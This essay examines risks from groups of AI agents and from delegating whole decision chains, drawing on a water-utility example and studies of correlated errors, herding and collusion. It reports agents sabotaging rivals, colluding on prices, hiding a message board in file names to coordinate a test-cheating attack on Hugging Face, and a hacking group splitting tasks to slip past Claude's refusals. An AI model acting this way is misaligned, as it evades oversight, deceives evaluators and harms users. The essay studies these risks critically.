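In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas guessing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

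Larger panels have not solved the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on similar tasks and found them equivalent to only about two independent judges.

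People disagreed strongly about many of these sentences, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that the models share. If so, the models are better judges than their scores suggest, but their opinions are no more independent.

Forecasts are even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that the correlation among six models' errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later ones. A utility would most want a second opinion about something new, where these models' errors were most alike.

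Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If a pipe has a 30% chance of failing, two perfect forecasters will both forecast 30% and miss by the same amount whatever happens. A high correlation between forecasters therefore doesn't prove they share a flaw, though it does mean the second forecast adds little to the first.

Shared mistakes can also affect organisations that never consult each other. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model misjudges may still be rejected by every firm.

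### Choosing a different reviewer

The obvious remedy is to pick a reviewer from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is the mistake that a reviewer is there to prevent. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual chances of accepting a false claim, the chance that both accept it is:

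p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 1% of false claims. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 4.2%, so even a reviewer with similar weaknesses catches more than half of the false claims the first model misses. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the figure to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate lowers the figure to 2.0%.

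Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. When the models came from different families instead of the same one, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A utility should therefore consider how accurate a reviewer is before considering who built it.

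An AI system can also choose reviewers by the mistakes they actually make. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members in panels of five and seven models. The models they removed were among the six most accurate individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The panels' accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models had been duplicating each other.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared mistakes that works when nobody knows the right answers. An engineer asks two models whether pipe A is older than pipe B, and separately whether it is newer. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. But if both models have the ages the wrong way round, their answers are consistent and the test misses the mistake.

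### A preference for familiar work

Reviewers can also be too generous to work that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

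Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between products based on two advertisements, one written by a person and one by a model. Models chose GPT-4's advertisements 89% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Only 13 people took part in the whole study, and the models are now old, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The models favoured model-written text in general, and this doesn't seem to be because each model recognises its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, though it could have missed an effect of less than about four percentage points. If the utility used one company's model to compare bids, a contractor who wrote a bid without AI could be at a disadvantage even if every rival had used a different company's model.

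### Copying the agents ahead

So far, the models have answered separately. When agents can see one another's choices, they can reach a worthless consensus even if their information is independent. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this happens and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose several agents decide in turn whether a district has a leak. Each has a private reading that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier agents' decisions but not their readings. The first agent follows its reading. The second does too, since if the two readings conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced. If both decide that there is a leak, the third should agree even if its own reading says otherwise, because two readings outweigh one. The third agent's decision then reveals nothing about its reading, so the fourth agent and all later ones are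 in the same position as the third.

The first two readings are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two agents start again. The line therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 out of 58 cases, about 15.5%, whether it has 50 agents or 10,000. If 101 agents had reported their readings, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

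Every agent in the line reasons correctly, but their consensus rests on only two readings, so one careful inspection that everyone can see might overturn it.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents copy each other in this way. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. The new version used 13 models and about 168,000 agents. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.

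Seeing the counts moved the agents' recommendations away from their independent taste about nine times as far, on average, as it had moved people's choices. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the ratio was about four. In that version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Human groups had moved back towards independent taste over time in 15 of 16 cases, but on average the AI groups did not.

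More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and the agents only read the lyrics. There is also no correct song to recommend.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on investment decisions and found that AI agents herded less than people. But *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* links herding among trading agents to how many of the same documents they retrieve. Agents that never see each other's trades could still trade in the same direction if they read the same news.

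Discussion can spread both good and bad answers. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied over 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Discussing mathematics questions made the groups more accurate, because agents with the right answer were the most persuasive. On political statements, where nothing similar kept opinions stable, groups often shifted toward the political right.

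Groups of similar models seem to benefit least from consulting one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that, on hard problems, copies of one model often did worse after debating than a single copy did alone. Shehata and Li (2026) report that adding agents to groups dominated by related models made wrong answers more stable instead of correcting them. Mixing models may help, since *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that differences between agents dampened the growth of small individual biases into a shared one.

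The leak example suggests an easier remedy: agents can pass on their readings as well as their conclusions, though they must also take in what they receive. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026) proved in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that, in a simplified model, if each agent's attention is narrow enough, the effective number of opinions stays limited however many agents join.

### What changes as messages pass along

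A manager asks for a repair schedule that never leaves the dialysis patients on Mill Lane without water. The planning agent tells a scheduling agent to avoid Mill Lane in the mornings, when most of the patients use their machines. The scheduling agent books the shutoff for an afternoon. Each agent has shortened the instruction in a reasonable way, but the resulting schedule leaves the patients without water, which the manager had ruled out. If a condition has a 95% chance of being passed on intact at each handover, the chance that it is still intact after ten handovers is only about 60%.

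According to *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, a chain of agents passing on a manager's instructions can fail in ways that no single agent's behaviour explains. Sending the manager's original words with every instruction would help, because each agent could then compare its task with the request.

Splitting a task can also hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for a spying campaign. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other copies of Claude. A person who read all the instructions together would have been much more likely to recognise an attack.

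An approval can seem to carry more authority as agents pass it on. If the planning agent writes "approved, go ahead", a sub-agent may record this as the manager's approval, especially if it receives the planner's orders in the same form as a person's. The automatic approver in Claude Code avoids part of this problem by ignoring what the agent says about earlier permissions. A utility could go further and keep approvals in a register that only people can write to, so that any agent could check whether a manager had agreed.

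Even a genuine check can end up covering only the paperwork. Jeremy McEntire, an engineer who studied groups of AI agents, told the trade magazine GEN that an AI system in a factory might clear a batch "because the documentation fits the channel", although nobody had fixed the underlying problem. McEntire was making a prediction based on his own experiments, not reporting an actual case. The prediction is plausible because an approver that sees only documents can't tell whether the problem has been fixed.

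False data are hard to stop without also blocking useful data. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful agent could have identified the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

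Another experiment tested the opposite skill, taking a colleague's information seriously. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Making agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout, but would also make them more likely to dismiss a colleague who knew something important.

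### Getting in the way, fighting and colluding

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims hinder each other. In conflict, agents have incompatible aims. In collusion, agents cooperate when someone else needs them not to. Anthropic has produced all three in experiments.

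The miscoordination happened when agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead of one another by submitting requests very frequently. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents used the same strategy at the same time because they were so alike, much as one agent in the farming example made the same analytical choices in 91% of runs.

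Anthropic created a conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested began sabotaging their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Sometimes the agents agreed to test which language was fastest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. That is better than sabotage, but an agent that bargains on someone's behalf has no obvious right to concede the whole task. A person reading the exchange could have asked the three users what they wanted.

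Collusion is possible without any messages. Suppose three companies sell the same fitting, which costs them $10, for $14. They share 300 customers a day equally, so each earns $400 a day. A company that cuts its price to $13 gets all 300 customers and earns $900 a day until the others match the cut, after which all three earn $300 a day. If the others take a day to match it, the company gains $500 and then earns $100 a day less than it did at $14. If their software matches the cut within an hour of a ten-hour trading day, the company gains only $50, which half a day of lower earnings cancels out. Each company can work this out alone and leave its price at $14.

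In Anthropic's pricing experiment, between three and eight agents with the same costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, which Anthropic also classes as collusion. The telling sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost. Identical prices aren't enough to prove it, because fierce competition would also drive sellers with equal costs to the same price.

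Reading the agents' messages would have exposed the first arrangement but not the second, which involved no messages. A buyer can make tacit coordination harder by changing what sellers observe. If the utility asks each contractor for one sealed bid, the contractors' agents can't see a rival's price in time to match it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers described the attack at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), the test involved 1,200 agents. They were supposed to work individually, but they found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in the attack.

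According to Anderson, the agents had built a hidden message board out of file names in an internal software store. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. They shared attack methods, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. This resembles the line of agents looking for a leak, except that these agents copied a judgement about whether the attack was acceptable.

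The agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hammond and colleagues had warned that groups could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member had. The shared methods fit the warning about capabilities, since some agents might have failed alone. It is less certain that the group developed new goals. Anderson notes that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour without creating it. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models less likely to refuse, so the attack doesn't show how often agents would do this under normal safeguards.

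### What consultation does well

Reading those 70,000 messages at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks, so people would not have read them before anyone acted on them. If AI systems did not consult one another, many tasks would realistically be done by a single system without a second opinion, or not done at all.

AI reviewers can also outperform tired people. For example, Anthropic's automatic approver caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. An AI reviewer may make similar mistakes to the agent it checks, but it can still catch many errors that a manager with limited attention would miss.

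Groups can also search more widely. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, with a shared forum where they reviewed each other's findings and a separate agent to decide which findings were new and valid. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21, with about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections, and within them the two methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The group chose where to look, built its own tools and specialised, so its main advantage was finding flaws that the assigned searches would have missed.

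### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A mathematical proof is the hardest case for anyone who wants people to read such exchanges. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If each agent had written only a page an hour, their exchanges would have filled 880,000 pages.

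A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to read the agents' exchanges to know that it is correct. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that passes is valid even if the agents misled each other, copied each other or agreed for bad reasons while producing it. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

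When a reliable check is available, a group searching for an answer needs only one success. Shared mistakes then only waste effort, whereas in a vote they can make the group's answer wrong. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a proof, the group would almost certainly succeed, but if they all tried the same thing, its chance would still be 0.1%. Variety is therefore valuable in both voting and searching, but a lack of it does less damage when a check catches the errors.

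A proof checker can't show where the ideas came from or who deserves credit for them. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Davenport reports that the company also said it "couldn't rule out" that the agents had accessed a researcher's data. A readable record of the agents' work might have helped settle the dispute.

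Few tasks have a check this good:

| Task | A check that doesn't rely on the agents' judgement | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Finding a security flaw | Trying the attack on an isolated copy of the program | Which flaws the agents missed |
| Writing software | Tests that the agents can't see or change | Anything that the tests don't cover |
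| Predicting which pipes will fail | Leaving some flagged pipes in the ground | Whether the answer is worth the bursts |
| Choosing between two defensible analyses | None | Which question the utility wants answered |
| Weighing a cheaper repair against a second day without water | None | How much residents' inconvenience should count |

Agents may also attack the check. A list of correct answers is useful for testing agents only if they can't get hold of it, and the Hugging Face attack was an attempt to obtain such a list. A proof checker is safer because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone prove something false, as long as the agents can't alter the program.

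Adding more agents can't improve the check for the last two rows. The agents can list the options and calculate their consequences, but if 10,000 of them agree that residents should accept a second day without water, that agreement mainly reflects the agents' own judgment and gives the utility very little information about the residents.

### Limiting the size of groups

Davenport wants governments to outlaw large groups of agents. Davenport argues that agents need human oversight, that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and that the potential for harm grows with the number of agents. Communication alone makes this plausible, since ten agents form 45 pairs that could exchange messages and 10,000 agents form almost 50 million.

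Anderson points out that many agents at an AI company may work in the same codebase or read the same website, so something there that makes one of them misbehave could affect all the others at once. A fault that appears in 1% of cases will usually affect none of ten independent agents. If 10,000 agents react identically, the fault will also usually affect none of them, but occasionally it will affect all 10,000. A company that has seen a long run of normal days may be unprepared for that.

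One reply is that no single group size separates safe groups from dangerous ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied randomly paired agents that were rewarded for choosing the same word. According to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that includes one of the researchers, some groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured, and larger groups became more predictable. The summary also reports that the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A limit of ten would therefore be too high for some groups and far too low for others.

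But the same experiment supports a different kind of limit. If a large group can reach the opposite result from a small one, we can't reliably predict what 2,000 agents will do by testing 20. It could be reasonable to require companies to test a group at full size, in isolation, before giving the agents access to anything important.

A limit on team size would also be easy to avoid. A company could divide 9,000 agents into 1,000 groups of nine and let the groups exchange results. It could also have one agent do the work of ten, one task after another. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to be a group, so the limit might not have applied to them. Blocking their means of communication would have been more direct.

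Criminals would ignore the rule, while people who defend software would lose the benefit of searches like the one with 45 agents. This objection is strong if the main danger is deliberate misuse. It is weaker if the main danger is accidents at large companies, such as the Hugging Face attack, because those companies are easier to find and regulate than criminals.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a reason not to ban large groups of agents outright. The risks depend on what the agents can access and on whether anything outside the group tests their results. The utility could let 500 agents search old inspection records on an isolated computer, where the worst outcome is a useless report, but allow only a few to operate valves.

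Davenport could answer that almost anyone can count agents, whereas companies will keep arguing about whether a system is isolated or a check is good enough. A government could address this by setting a low default limit and raising it for a company only after an outside inspector has tried to get past the isolation and slip wrong answers through the check.

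## Whether to delegate the whole chain

A utility delegates the whole chain when it lets an AI system choose the questions, gather and analyse the data, pick the pipes and order the work. Each step might be worth delegating by itself, but delegating all of them is a different decision, because a system that chooses its own questions also influences which problems it will face.

### When an imperfect agent is good enough

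People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs. Investors, for example, pay advisers fees they would rather avoid because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a similar trade-off makes sense with an AI system. It considers a principal, the person delegating, who is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its goals match their own, and how great its reach is, meaning the options and problems open to it.

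The strictest standard is that the principal should prefer the agent's choice on every possible problem. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if both want the same things, this requires "total trust":

E(X | the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

E is the principal's own expectation, and the condition must hold for every quantity X and every number t. A manager who totally trusts the system and learns that it expects at least 40 bursts next year will also expect at least 40. The same must hold for repair bills, rainfall and everything else that could affect a decision.

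The condition is even harder to meet if the principal's and agent's goals might differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent must share any preference between actions that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. They conclude that delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment.

Limiting the problems makes the condition much easier to satisfy. In one example, a principal will face only bets on whether it rains and has no idea of the odds. The agent is badly underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance when rain is certain and a 40% chance when it is impossible. Whatever the bet, the principal never does worse on average by letting this agent choose. But a principal who knew about the underconfidence would still disagree with the agent about some bets. When the agent gives rain a 60% chance, it will refuse to pay 90 cents for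 a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, while that principal would accept.

A principal can also settle for doing better on average over the problems that are likely to come up. Even then, delegating to an agent who knows more may not help. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If Alice opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding whether to open it. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she can't tell which. His choices then earn her 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision.

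### Different problems for a more capable agent

So far, the principal and the agent have faced the same problems. An AI system with more options will run into situations that a person never would, so the principal has to compare two different sets of problems. In simplified form, the principal should delegate if

Σ m′(g) · V′(g) ≥ Σ m(g) · V(g)

where g is a problem, m(g) is how often it comes up when the principal is in charge, and V(g) is the average result of the principal's choices on it. The symbols with a dash are the same quantities when the agent is in charge. All the results are in the principal's own terms, whatever the agent wants.

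Having more options can be a reason to delegate to someone, even if they are no better at deciding. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and goals, yet Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob charged 1 per box.

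But reach can also make things worse. Suppose a person averages 5 per problem. An AI system earns 9 on most problems but loses 300 on rare ones that arise only because it can do more. At the utility, an engineer adjusts one valve at a time, while the system can adjust every valve in the city at once and occasionally sends a surge through the whole network. If q is the share of problems that end this way, delegation pays if

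9(1 − q) − 300q > 5

which means that q must be below 4/309, or about 1.3%.

| Share of problems that lose 300 | Average result with the AI system |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 7.5 |
| 1% | 5.9 |
| 1.3% | 5.0 |
| 2% | 2.8 |
| 3% | −0.3 |

A system that handles 98 out of 100 problems much better than a person is still a bad choice if it handles the other two badly enough.

### Finding out the rate

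The utility can't learn q from its old records, because engineers working one valve at a time never caused a surge. A simulation will contain only the kinds of failure its designers thought of. The remaining option is to try the system and count the failures.

If q is exactly at the limit, the system has a 27% chance of getting through 100 problems without a disaster. The utility could rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence only after about 230 problems without one. If the rare loss is 30,000 instead of 300, the limit falls to about 0.013%, and the number of disaster-free problems needed rises to roughly 22,500. Larger losses therefore require longer trials, and each failure during the trial does more damage.

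Herrmann and colleagues also considered a principal who faces similar problems repeatedly, sometimes delegates, and learns from the results which choice works better. In preliminary simulations, the principal ended up with the right policy. They say trial and error helps less as the stakes rise, and recommend working out the expected result beforehand for decisions that are made once or could do great damage.

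When the AI system also supplies the data, even a long trial may mislead. Suppose the true rate is 3%, but the system records only a third of the disasters and counts the rest as successes. It might record old age as the cause when a main bursts after a surge. The utility would see a rate of 1% and an average of 5.9, and conclude that the system was beating its engineers, although the true average is −0.3. This can happen without any deception, because a system whose goals leave out the harm from surges would also place no value on information about them, and so has no reason to investigate why the main burst.

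Sometimes the utility doesn't need to estimate the rate at all. If it limits the system to one valve at a time, surges might become impossible and the average might drop from 9 to 7. The restricted system would then do better than the engineers whatever q is, and better than the unrestricted system if q is above about 0.65%. I expect that in many real cases the best option will be to delegate most of the work but limit what the system can do.

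### When everyone delegates

Even if each organisation does this calculation carefully, the combined effect of their decisions might be bad. Three works by AI researchers develop this worry. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a society that gets steadily better at pursuing goals it can measure, such as reducing reported crime, and less able to pursue goals it can't measure, such as reducing actual crime. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a network of automated companies that eventually trade mainly with each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state together.

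They emphasise different things, but one argument runs through all three works:

1. Competition rewards organisations that delegate more to AI.
2. As they do, more of what people know comes to them through AI.
3. People become less able to judge what they are told.
4. Correcting a mistake requires knowledge that doesn't depend on whatever made the mistake.

If all four are true, people could gradually lose their real authority while keeping every formal right to decide, without any system having to seize control. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

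Critch adds that it might not matter who takes each step. In one version, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another the order is reversed. Banks either fall behind or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because the less automated companies lose out. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading a single company to slow down may likewise achieve very little.

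Kulveit and colleagues explain why this could be hard to reverse. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's work. A state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its own user wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

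### Competition

AI companies are a good place to test the first premise, because they compete fiercely and can use their own models before anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

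Ratings of this kind could easily be too high or too low, and a quarter of the work may be more or less than a quarter of what matters. But a constant bias is unlikely to explain the increase since February, because the ratings would have to miss nearly all of Claude's leadership in one month and not in the other.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. A rival that refused to delegate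 would be little affected by a 1.1-fold disadvantage, but probably wouldn't survive long with a 2.9-fold one.

Competition can also reward companies that delegate when they shouldn't. If a company bears only 50 of the 300 lost in each disaster and its neighbours bear the rest, it gains by delegating whenever q is below 6.8%, although delegation does more harm than good overall once q is above 1.3%. Even a company that bears the full loss may go a year or more without a disaster. If q is 2% and each company handles 20 problems a year, about two thirds of those that delegate will have no disaster that year, and they will average 9 per problem while their cautious rivals average 5. Investors looking at one year's accounts would wrongly conclude that delegating is better.

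Competition explains why companies would delegate more to AI systems, but it doesn't show that automated companies will stop serving people. A company whose AI system does what its shareholders want can automate as fully as any other and has no obvious reason to fall behind. The argument that companies will stop serving people also depends on AI systems pursuing something slightly different from what people want, or on shareholders wanting things that are bad for everybody else.

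### Where people's knowledge comes from

More than half of the about 250,000 conversations with Claude in one study involved someone delegating a consequential task, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of these people checked the result against anything else.

Research on AI itself is a clearer example, because Anthropic used AI to estimate how much of the work AI was leading. Outsiders can't easily repeat the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose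 that the report had been redacted, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

Even limited access for outside evaluators made a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Most companies have had no such outside evaluation. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

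These examples only partly support the second premise, because the people who run Anthropic decided what to redact, and they could decide differently. People also learn plenty without any AI system, such as when they turn on a tap and no water comes out. The premise is most plausible for things that people never observe directly, such as the condition of a pipe under the road.

### Loss of skill

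Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Delegation can therefore look safer under its first supervisors than it will be in twenty years.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that as automation took over more, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but people became less aware of what was happening and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once machines went from analysing information to selecting actions. This is some of the best evidence against delegating the whole chain, since it suggests that an organisation keeps most of its ability to recover if it delegates only the first two of the four functions. The experiments mostly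 used simulated tasks over short periods, so they measured inattention better than they measured the loss of skills over years.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors' skill at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

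Doctors who get used to a highlighted screen may well look less carefully at a plain one. But the patients weren't randomly assigned and could have differed between the two periods. The clinics also performed more colonoscopies after the AI arrived (1,382 compared with 795), so the doctors may have been busier. And three months is a very short time to lose a skill that took thousands of procedures to acquire. I think a change in habits is more likely than a loss of ability, but a missed adenoma harms the patient either way.

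Experiments on learning are easier to interpret. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had hardly saved them any time. People who asked it for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

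Whether people lose skills by using AI depends partly on how the tool works. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well on the exam as those classmates. But that version takes more effort to design and gives people less of what they ask for.

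Anthropic employees have noticed the same trade-off. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. In interviews, some engineers said they could now work in more areas but were getting less practice at some skills, and worried about losing the deeper ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to begin before AI can do a job. A student who thinks AI will read scans within ten years may see training as a radiologist as a poor investment, and a hospital may see paying for that training the same way. The resulting shortage of radiologists then gives hospitals a reason to adopt AI sooner.

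However, people can lose a skill and still judge whether a machine has it. Few accountants today could do long division as fast as their predecessors, but this hasn't made calculator errors harder to detect. The third premise needs the narrower claim that people lose the particular skills they'd need to recognise bad results. The evidence from colonoscopy comes closest to supporting this, because a doctor would need to be able to find an adenoma without help to discover that the AI had missed it.

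### What correcting a mistake takes

The fourth premise is true in a weak sense, since nobody can correct a mistake without some sign that it has happened, but the sign can be very crude. Residents with flooded basements know something went wrong, and they can force the utility to act without understanding how the system chose its pipes. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a bad proof that no mathematician has read.

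Other mistakes leave no such sign. If the system neglects a district where people rarely complain, the bursts there may look like bad luck. Christiano's examples are mostly of this kind. A police force that wants fewer complaints could prevent crime or make complaining harder, and the statistics would look equally good for a while. People can respond by choosing better measures. Christiano expects this to work until improving the measures becomes so complicated that people delegate that too, to a system with its own easily measured target.

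*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that easily measured goals have always been easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, for human institutions as well as for machines, so this argument depends on AI widening the gap considerably. AI might not widen it that much, because a language model can read 10,000 open-ended complaints about the police, which used to be nearly impossible to measure. But an organisation with a target for complaints will use the same ability to meet the target.

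A mistake can be hard to undo even after people notice it. In Critch's story, people eventually agree that the automated companies are harming them, but by then they depend on those companies for basic needs. On a smaller scale, a utility that dismissed its inspectors five years ago might discover that its AI system is choosing badly and still have to use it while hiring and training new inspectors.

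### The case for delegating more

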